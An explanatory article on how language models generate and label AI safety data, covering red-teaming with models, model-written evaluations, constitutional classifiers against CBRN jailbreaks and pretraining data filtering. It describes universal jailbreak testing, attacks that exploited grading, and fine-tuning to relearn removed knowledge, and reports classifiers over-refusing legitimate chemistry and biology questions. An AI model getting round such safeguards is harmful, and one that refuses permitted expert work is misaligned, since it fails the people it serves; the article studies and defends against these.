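# Language models in the making of AI safety datasets, and the disclosure of their use in research papers

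## How language models came into safety datasets and research papers

Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short) learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to requests. AI safety researchers study how they cause harm and how to prevent it. Since 2022, researchers have also used models for part of this work: writing test questions, sorting replies into harmful and harmless, choosing the documents used to train new models, and helping with the code and prose of papers. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, publishers and conferences began to make rules about some of these uses, mostly about what authors must disclose.

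### One paper, three roles

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the ways researchers use language models in a paper. Researchers want to measure how often a chatbot helps people who mean harm. They describe the harms to a second model, show it ten examples, and have it write 2,000 requests, such as how to make a toxic gas at home, how to humiliate a classmate, or how to find out where a stranger lives. They send every request to the chatbot. The second model then labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the researchers review 100 of those labels themselves. A coding assistant writes the script that counts the labels and edits the English in the introduction. The paper reports that the chatbot gave harmful help 12% of the time.

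In this story, the chatbot is the object of study, the second model produces data, and the coding assistant helps with research and writing. A single commercial model could fill all three roles in one paper, so readers learn almost nothing about the model's role from a bare statement that "the authors used an LLM".

The effect of a model's mistake depends on its role. If the chatbot gives out a recipe for toxic gas, that is one of the study's findings. If the second model marks polite refusals as harmful, the 12% figure is wrong, but nothing in the paper looks amiss. The assistant's uses also differ in importance, because a bug in its counting script damages the result and a clumsy sentence doesn't.

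### Generating, labelling and filtering

The second model did two jobs. It generated the requests, producing new text that researchers call synthetic data. It also labelled the replies, assigning each one to a category, and a model that does this is called a classifier. The invented authors could have added a filter, which scores each item and removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers also filter the documents for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

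Anyone with the dataset can spot a badly generated question or check a doubtful label against its text, but they can't tell whether a filter wrongly removed an item unless someone kept the discarded items.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how it was processed, including the models, instructions, sources, filters and human checks involved. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem specific to model-made data. The developers of leading models keep their training sources secret, so when such a model writes or cleans a dataset, some of the sources behind the dataset are unknown too.

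Disclosure is the part of that record that authors publish. It may appear in the methods section or in an AI-use statement, which lists the tasks done with AI tools. Guidelines differ on how much it should contain. One set of journal guidelines in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) required a description of the content that the tool created or edited, plus the tool's name, version and manufacturer.

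Safety researchers often have good reason to withhold part of the record, because the data can do harm. Some of it contains dangerous knowledge, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some is abusive, and some contains personal data such as a real phone number. The invented authors could safely print their request about toxic gas, but they would have to withhold the replies that answer it well, even though a sceptical reader would most want to see those.

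### The first model-written tests

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built an early version of the invented paper's design at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and until then people had mostly written the attacks by hand. The target was a copy of DeepMind's model Gopher, set up as a chatbot. The team gave another copy the opening of a numbered list, "List of questions to ask someone", and had it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. A simple filter removed anything without a question mark. A classifier then flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive.

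The team also trained the question-writing model to provoke more offence. More than 40% of its questions then drew offensive replies, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Other runs drew out personal data: the chatbot gave real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details and repeated private text from its training data.

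All of these rates are based on what the classifier flagged, and Perez and colleagues warned that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. A person can find false alarms by looking through the flagged replies, but harmful replies the classifier missed are harder to find because nobody is going to read all half a million.

A second paper that Perez led in 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, examined models' dispositions rather than offensive replies. Its data include 24,500 multiple-choice questions from the AI company Anthropic, in 16 categories such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions. Models wrote the rest and, when prompted separately, also decided which answers counted as the behaviour in question. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

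*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, an October 2024 post from a training programme for safety researchers, compared the human-written and model-written questions. If both sets measured the same thing, a model should answer them similarly. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In rare cases the answer choices contained hints, such as "PICK THIS". Some questions appeared ten times or more. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the entire answer key was reversed.

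If that last fault was still in the data at the time of the comparison, it alone could explain much of the widest gap, because an inverted key turns a true 12% into 88%. The post offers another explanation, which is that an older model wrote the questions. Questions from a newer model narrowed the average gap to two or three points, but only after the researchers steered it towards the topics that people had chosen. Whichever explanation is right, the inverted key reached the published dataset even though it affected an entire category and was not a subtle error.

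The human-written questions were imperfect too. A judge model gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones. The higher score is generous for a model-written set with those faults, which casts some doubt on the judge. The researchers responded by using models more, with more checks. A newer model generated questions and their answer keys in batches of 40, and the researchers discarded any question that a judge model scored below 7. They saved the discarded questions in a separate file so that a person could look for good ones.

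### From testing to training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used model-made data to train a model as well as to test it. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without human labels of what is harmful. Instead of collecting labels, they wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language principles, with 16 for each of the method's two stages. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

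The first stage starts from 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the other 140,335. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, answers each prompt, often harmfully. The same model then criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it, repeating the process for a total of four rounds. The researchers train a new model on the rewrites.

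In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model judged which was less harmful under another randomly drawn principle. Each label was a pair of probabilities, one for each reply, which preserved the feedback model's uncertainty. The researchers combined these labels with 135,296 comparisons in which people had judged helpfulness, and trained a preference model on both to score replies. Those scores were the reward in a last round of training.

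People wrote the principles, and a model alone produced the harmlessness labels. Crowd workers then talked with the trained models and preferred the constitutional ones to models that had learned from human labels of harm. Bai and colleagues tested models' ability to make such judgements on 438 comparisons for which researchers had fixed the right answer beforehand. They also read samples of the criticisms and found them often inaccurate or overstated, though the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. The evidence that the method worked therefore concerns the finished assistant, and does not show how many of the individual labels were right.

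The team published the principles and the example prompts, but outsiders need a helpful-only model to repeat the first stage, and laboratories mostly do not release such models. Anthropic later used constitutions to generate harmful and harmless examples for training classifiers.

By the end of 2024, model-written safety data was common. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 21 of the 102 released since 2023 were written entirely by models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. According to the October 2024 post, about 45% of the benchmarks in the same catalogue had at least some model-written questions. Of the 59 datasets released in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, so a flawed question can end up in papers whose authors never used the model that wrote it.

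### The rules of 2023

Rules about models in research papers began with concern over authorship, after some papers named ChatGPT as an author. A *Nature* news item, *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), reported that many scientists disapproved. In January 2023, the publisher Springer Nature responded with two principles, that no model can be an author and that researchers who use one should document it in the methods or acknowledgements. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reprinted them. The preprint server arXiv adopted much the same position on 31 January, in a policy that UKSG (2023) reproduced in full. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, followed on 13 February.

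They all reasoned that an author must take responsibility for the work, which a program cannot do. COPE added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Under the same rule, the people who sign a paper are responsible for everything in it, including what a model wrote.

Venues disagreed about whether models could write any of a paper's text. The *Science* journals banned it outright. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, also prohibited generated text for 2023, except where a paper presented it as part of its experimental analysis. This exception separated model output that a paper studied from text that a model wrote for the paper, and without it a safety paper full of chatbot transcripts could not have appeared there. ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* explained that authors could still use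 models to polish their own sentences, and that the organisers would investigate complaints but not run automated detection.

The computational linguistics conference ACL chose to make authors disclose some uses of language models rather than ban the models. Its chairs added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that every author had to fill in, and published the answers alongside accepted papers. Authors did not have to report help with language alone. If they let a model draft descriptions of well-known ideas, they had to specify where and convince reviewers that they had checked the text. The chairs discouraged submissions in which a model supplied both the ideas and the words.

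The outright ban at *Science* lasted until November. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023), the journals then allowed generated text if authors disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt, but still did not allow AI to be listed as an author. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose policy many computer science conferences borrow, also bars AI authors. Research Information reports that authors who submit papers to arXiv with clear signs of unchecked model output now risk a one-year ban.

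### Four questions for any case

Most of these rules were developed to address text written with models. COPE's statement also covers the collection and analysis of data, but the use of models to make data has mainly fallen under the older custom that researchers describe their methods. A reader judging a paper in which models did some of the work can ask what the model did, what people checked, what the authors disclosed, and what an outsider could verify.

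*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) is a convenient test case because it studies AI-use statements and includes one of its own. Mohapatra and Pruthi used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find 13,867 such statements in papers from two conferences, ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025, and to label what each contained. Three researchers labelled 100 of the statements by hand. The model scored 90.6% against their labels for which tasks a statement mentioned, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The code and papers are public, so an outsider could repeat the count. The methods section describes all this, but the paper's own AI-use statement mentions only a coding assistant. Someone who read only that statement would not learn that the main counts depend on Gemini.

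Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI help with each of 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic datasets scored highest, at 4.02 out of 5. But only 2.1% of the AI-use statements they counted in ICLR papers and 2.5% of those in EMNLP papers mentioned it, while 96.5% and 81.4% mentioned editing the paper's text. Part of the difference must be that far more authors use AI to edit text than to generate data. Some authors probably did generate data with AI but described it only in their methods sections, so it wouldn't appear in a count of AI-use statements.

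## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: generating harmful and harmless examples

In some papers, generating data is the main method, and the authors describe it at length. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers to guard Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One checks the user's input, the other checks Claude's output, and either can block the exchange. Language models wrote the harmful training examples for both classifiers and many of the harmless ones.

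Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past such training, and a universal jailbreak does so for nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks for CBRN weapons because a person with no scientific training would need dependable answers to many questions in a row to make such a weapon, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

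### From written rules to trained classifiers

The work starts with a constitution whose rules describe subjects, rather than good conduct as in *Constitutional AI*. The published example deals with chemical weapons. Its rules on harmful content cover acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting round the controls on buying them.

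The harmless list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, the chemistry of baking, and subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as making a sandwich. It also includes counterfeiting money and creating a fake ID, which count as harmless because the classifiers are meant to detect only chemical weapons. A few entries seem to be included because they share wording with the harmful list. One is "Increasing concentration when working", while the harmful list has a rule about concentrating chemical agents.

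A helpful-only model then writes requests that cover the range of rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The output classifier needs examples of dangerous answers, which the ordinary Claude would refuse to write. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, so another model finds and removes the refusals, which could otherwise teach the classifier that a polite refusal is dangerous. In describing this stage, the paper does not mention anyone reading individual examples.

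Models then paraphrase the examples and translate them into other languages, and the researchers add known jailbreak styles and different system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation). The meaning stays the same, so each variant keeps its label. Classifiers trained on more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks.

For an early prototype, a helpful-only model also generated new attacks for training. The researchers left this material out of a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to what the rules defined as harmful that they made the training signal less clear. They also added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not from Claude's users.

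The team made both classifiers by training language models further on the labelled examples. The input classifier reads the whole request inside a fixed set of instructions and completes a sentence that gives its verdict. The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge an answer while Claude is still writing it. Each training answer has one label for the whole text. After every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer is harmful, and training penalises errors in every estimate. As training continues, the penalty at each token gradually shifts from the latest estimate to the highest so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single estimate above a threshold stops the answer for good.

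### What the classifiers blocked and what they refused

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, offering up to $15,000 for each one found. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten test questions answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme, so the two accounts either cover different programmes or disagree. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

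For the next version, the team wrote many more harmless rules, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then ran thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts alone and 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 random conversations from the website, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%.

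The 95% figure depends heavily on models, which reworded many of the attempts, wrote the marking schemes using a helpful-only model's answers, and graded the results. In the earlier test with people, Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring entries had mostly exploited the marking rather than the classifiers. The refusal figure is more reliable because it comes from real conversations and a block is easy to recognise.

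But 0.38 points is an average over everything people ask Claude. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is much more advanced. A working chemist would therefore have been blocked far more often than the average implies. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attributed the mistakes to the small model's limited understanding of chemistry.

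The team also trained classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless rules, keeping only the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the harmless-rule examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. These examples probably help because the researchers set the threshold so that the system refuses only a small share of harmless conversations. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent questions about chemistry, the researchers have to raise the threshold to let those questions through, which also lets through more of the dangerous ones.

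They then removed one group of harmless rules at a time: chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday subjects. Each removal made the classifiers worse, particularly the output classifier.

### What changed in 2026

The later version differs more in its design than in its data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads Claude's answer together with the request. To save computing, they added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier.

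The new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

In a month of live traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that a chemistry-only system caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production figure of 0.073% for their own build of the older design, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

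The training data still comes from the 2025 pipeline, which labelled each exchange as either harmful or harmless. For the probe, the researchers replaced these labels with probabilities from another classifier, which they had built from Claude Sonnet 4. The original labels worked about as well. One of their ideas for future work is to use training data that looks more like real traffic.

Specialists still have harmless requests refused, even though average refusal rates are low. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many of them were false alarms. The company continued to bar work in virology and toxicology.

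### HaloGuard's matched pairs

The company Astroware AI and an Indian institute, Karunya, adapted the method for a classifier that anyone can download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the classifier, which reads only requests and comes in two sizes. It covers 29 harmful subjects, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 areas of ordinary harmless text. The developers divided these into 2,940 narrow subcategories and generated examples for each.

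The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records. Harmful requests make up 35.0% of them and ordinary harmless text 17.2%. The largest group, at 47.9%, is harmless requests that are borderline because they share a topic or vocabulary with harmful ones.

In an invented example of how the developers make a matched pair, a rule forbids help with forged documents, and one of its subcategories is fake doctor's notes. The constitution lists words that honest and dishonest requests share, such as "doctor's note" and "missed exam", and the honest uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for forgery. A model then writes a harmful request: "Write a doctor's note saying I had flu on Monday, so I can resit the exam I skipped." It also writes a harmless partner: "How does a university check that a doctor's note for a missed exam is real?"

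The partner keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary but has a different purpose. HaloGuard's developers choose that purpose from nine legitimate ones, including history, journalism and, as here, detection. A classifier that reacts only to the words "doctor's note" will get one of the two requests wrong. The developers also forbid operational detail in the harmless example, because a partner that explained how to copy a clinic's letterhead would teach the classifier to treat forgery as harmless.

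Harmful and harmless requests can both appear in any format or language. For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful requests, and the classifier learned to treat foreign scripts as a warning sign. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers now translate both requests in a pair, and keep the pair and all its variants together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier could do well on a test request merely by recognising its similarity to one in the training data.

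Models and automatic filters do most of the checking. One judge model compares records with the constitution and rewrites those that deviate from it. The developers log the rejected and rewritten records. Another check uses web search to look up the real laws, agencies and cases named in the harmless examples. During development, it corrected errors in about 3% of the citations.

On seven sets of test prompts, the smaller HaloGuard model averaged 90.9 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The best competing open classifier averaged 87.0. The smaller model did much worse in other languages, flagging 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data for those two groups. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and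 Korean, at 25.4%, and the false-alarm rate there is only 22.5%, so there must be another cause.

The report names the models that translated the English records, including Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but not the model that generated those records. Readers who want to check whether a particular model's tendencies shaped the dataset therefore don't know which model to examine.

### A nuclear classifier built from government indicators

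Much of the knowledge needed to write good rules about nuclear weapons is secret, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. After NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, the agency wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It left out anything too secret to share with Anthropic. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and announced it in August 2025.

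The NNSA and Anthropic could not share their best test material with each other, because the NNSA's was classified and Anthropic's came from users' private conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of test prompts from the agency's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff compared the scores with the expected labels. Government experts therefore checked the labels, a stronger human check than either constitutional pipeline describes for its training examples.

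The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts. A set of 300 would contain only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them.

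The purpose of the prompts is also somewhat unclear. Anthropic's post describes them only as test cases, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company also used them for training. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would overstate the classifier's performance.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that the generated examples had been more clear-cut than real conversations, many of which are ambiguous. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

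### Is it better to generate harmful text than to collect it?

One argument for generating examples with a model is that it spares people from reading and writing harmful material. To build a classifier of abuse by hand, a company has to pay people to read abusive messages for hours, and perhaps to write them. A model can do most of that work, but handing over all of it has a drawback, because people also find mistakes by reading the examples. In Anthropic's earlier model-written questions, whole answer keys were reversed, and somebody had to look at the questions to discover this. A team can read a small sample instead, but it will probably miss errors confined to a rare subject or a language that nobody on the team speaks.

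HaloGuard's developers used a model to check that translated requests had kept their harmful meaning. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched it off for several African languages and relied on simpler filters.

The argument for generating examples with a language model is stronger when real ones are rare. Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon, so even a huge archive of conversations would contain few examples, and it would be wrong to wait for more. Generation is also quick to repeat, so when Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness, they could adapt their classifiers without collecting new data by hand.

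The privacy argument is only partly right. Anthropic did not train its 2025 classifiers on users' conversations, though it used such conversations to measure refusals. HaloGuard's developers wanted their generated requests to sound real, so they gave the generator real prompts to imitate. Some came from WildChat and ToxicChat, public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. The generated requests are new, but their length, tone and vocabulary are modeled on real people's messages.

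However, generation also adds harmful text to the world, and how much this matters depends on what the model writes. HaloGuard's harmful records are requests, and a request for a forged note doesn't teach anyone to forge. But Anthropic's output classifier has to be trained on answers, and an accurate answer about chemical weapons is dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic has to guard these answers much as it guards the models that produced them.

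Generated examples may also be too obvious. *ToxiLab* (2024) tested how well freely available models write toxic training data and found that they tended to produce blunt hate speech and had trouble producing subtle hate speech. A classifier trained on such text may learn to detect only the blunt kind.

A related worry is that the examples reflect the generator's own idea of harm. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues makes this plausible, although it concerned the model they turned into a classifier, not the one that wrote the data. Of the three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku they started from, the one that had only been pretrained made the best classifier. The version trained to be harmless did worse, probably because it had already learned broader views, such as that all talk of explosives is dangerous. The helpful-only version also did worse. In both cases, earlier training seems to have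 interfered with applying the written rules.

Defenders of generated data can answer that human labels also depend on an idea of harm, and that a written constitution at least lets outsiders see what that idea is. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors and decided that the test's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. One test labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, and most people would agree with the developers that this was a mistake. However, the developers judged every case by their own constitution, which favours a classifier trained on it.

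### Who can use a helpful-only model

Publicly available models often refuse to write harmful examples, even for a researcher with good reasons. When *ToxiLab* asked six families of open models for hate speech, Gemma refused outright, LLaMA and Bloom produced usable examples at most 10% of the time, and Mistral and Vicuna did so at least 85% of the time. Refusals also leave unintended gaps in a dataset. Public models refused between 5% and 20% of HaloGuard's harmful translations in a typical language, and more in some. They presumably refused the worst requests most often, so the gaps are probably largest for the most dangerous content.

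Anthropic avoids most of this by using its own helpful-only models. It also uses their answers to measure success, because they show how much detail an unguarded chatbot would reveal. A university group without a helpful-only model would struggle to build a comparable output classifier for weapons content.

One reply to this complaint is that outsiders can manage without a laboratory's help on less dangerous subjects. *ToxiLab* fine-tuned Mistral on toxic text and used its output to train a small hate-speech classifier. The classifier's F1 score was 0.672 out of 1, compared with 0.628 when it was trained on examples from GPT-4. But this required thousands of human-labelled examples from proprietary datasets, which many researchers don't have. HaloGuard may be better evidence, since a small company built it with other developers' models, though it avoids the hardest part by reading only requests.

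For weapons, the case for keeping helpful-only models private is much stronger. Such a model will answer the questions the classifiers are meant to block, so releasing it would defeat their purpose. Sharing it with a few trusted testers is less risky. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave an American and a British government body access to helpful-only models and unprotected versions of Claude. The two bodies also received the classifiers' scores and details of the content rules, and they found serious weaknesses that Anthropic then worked to fix.

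This testing gives the public some independent scrutiny of the finished safeguards but less of the data, because the testers' job was to attack the classifiers and Anthropic mentions no audit of the training examples in its account. An academic who suspects that the generated examples are too obvious or mislabeled can read the published chemistry rules but cannot reproduce the examples from them.

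## Deep Ignorance and Anthropic's filter: removing weapons-related text from training data

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen what passes between the user and a model that already knows about weapons, so they only help while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that pretraining produced. Anyone can then run a copy without the classifiers, or train it further until it stops refusing. Some researchers therefore try to remove dangerous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

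Two teams published experiments of this kind in August 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed text about risky biology from the training data of open-weight models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so both teams used language models to help decide what to remove. Anthropic's team also used them to write the documents it tested its filters on.

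### A keyword list written by Llama

O'Brien and colleagues took their examples of risky text from WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the risky subjects and 66,360 on biology in general.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the risky papers, and the team set others aside to test the filter. Llama then had to confirm that each term, on its own, was related to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in the general papers, which left 6,178. They published a random sample of 100, mostly viruses, cells and laboratory materials. The sample also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the second check can't have been very strict.

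Under what the researchers call the strong filter, two listed terms are enough to remove a document. A weaker filter passes such documents to a classifier, built from the small model ModernBERT-Large, for a second opinion. The classifier learned from 198,184 documents:

| Source of the training documents | Risky | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts supplied with the benchmark | 15,231 | 59,041 |
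| Versions of such texts rewritten by a model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

The rewriting model turned papers into lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would also recognise the subject outside scientific papers. Each rewrite kept the label of its original. Rewrites make up two-thirds of the risky examples, so the classifier learned what dangerous text looks like mostly from a model's prose. It isn't entirely clear which model wrote them, because O'Brien and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B in their methods but list the generated data under the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in their breakdown of computing costs.

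The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. It also removed 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on better and more scientific text. When the classifier checked the flagged documents, the annealing figure fell to 4.96%. Even with this check in both stages, the whole pipeline used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and about half of that was for generating examples for the classifier.

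The researchers did not measure how many of the 35 million documents were really about risky biology, because labelling enough of them would have been a large job in itself. But they tested the keyword list on a set built like the classifier's training data. The list flagged 98% of the risky documents in that set (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were risky (its precision). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite the 44% in *Beyond Data Filtering* as an example of how imprecise cheap filters are.

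The precision is probably much lower on real web text, because more than a third of the test documents were risky, a far higher share than on the web. The last row of the table is a better guide, since it covers web documents that the keyword list had flagged. Llama labeled only 11% of them risky. If Llama's labels were correct and the sample was typical, nearly nine in ten of the strong filter's removals were mistakes.

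### What the filtered models no longer knew

The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, they trained the models with filtered data on some documents twice. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

WMDP turned out to be a poor test of knowledge. Someone who always chooses the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answer choices. Deep Ignorance drops those 405 questions and adds a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

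| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then the weaker one for annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second version, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it removed less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, possibly because some questions could still be answered using shortcuts. General ability, measured as an average over four standard tests, hardly changed. The classifier kept nearly half of the flagged annealing documents, and the model trained on them did about as badly on risky biology as the strong-filter model and slightly better on everything else, so the strong filter's extra removals achieved very little,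 at least in annealing.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to know how long this ignorance would last if someone deliberately trained the model on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, fail within several hundred steps of such training, and often far fewer. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid one of the best earlier methods, did not affect them.

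Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and argue that the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. The WMDP questions and papers cost their makers over $200,000. But a worse, much cheaper collection might work nearly as well, and the researchers say that the effect of a collection's quality on how well it works is poorly understood.

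Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They identified the proteins from a database that records which organism each comes from, so they didn't depend on a language model's judgement. The filter lowered performance on viral proteins but barely changed it on other proteins, and its effect grew with model size. But someone who had the missing sequences could restore the largest model's lost performance with at most about $80 of computing, so better labels alone won't make a filter permanent.

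More recently, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined a filter with pretraining steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, which in their case was medicine. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with the filter alone.

Filtering also leaves a model's reading comprehension intact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the risky papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could search too.

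The method doesn't seem to work on attitudes either. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but doesn't need any particular document to become abusive.

### The synthetic documents that backfired

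O'Brien and colleagues tested whether adding false information would make a model more ignorant than only leaving out true information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the risky papers in two ways. One set contained errors subtle enough to escape a non-expert. In the other, Claude changed the text drastically and kept bringing in high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the annealing data of filtered models.

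The false documents slightly slowed later relearning on the multiple-choice test. They did not help on the other measures, and they often raised the models' scores on risky biology. This was a surprise, since false descriptions of viruses shouldn't teach a model correct facts about them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors did not reinforce one another across papers, and the models probably never learned a consistent false picture.

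The team released two of these models, so other researchers can look for a better explanation. The problem appeared after a model had trained on the documents, and an experimenter who had checked only whether the documents were false, as instructed, would have missed it.

### Anthropic's six classifiers

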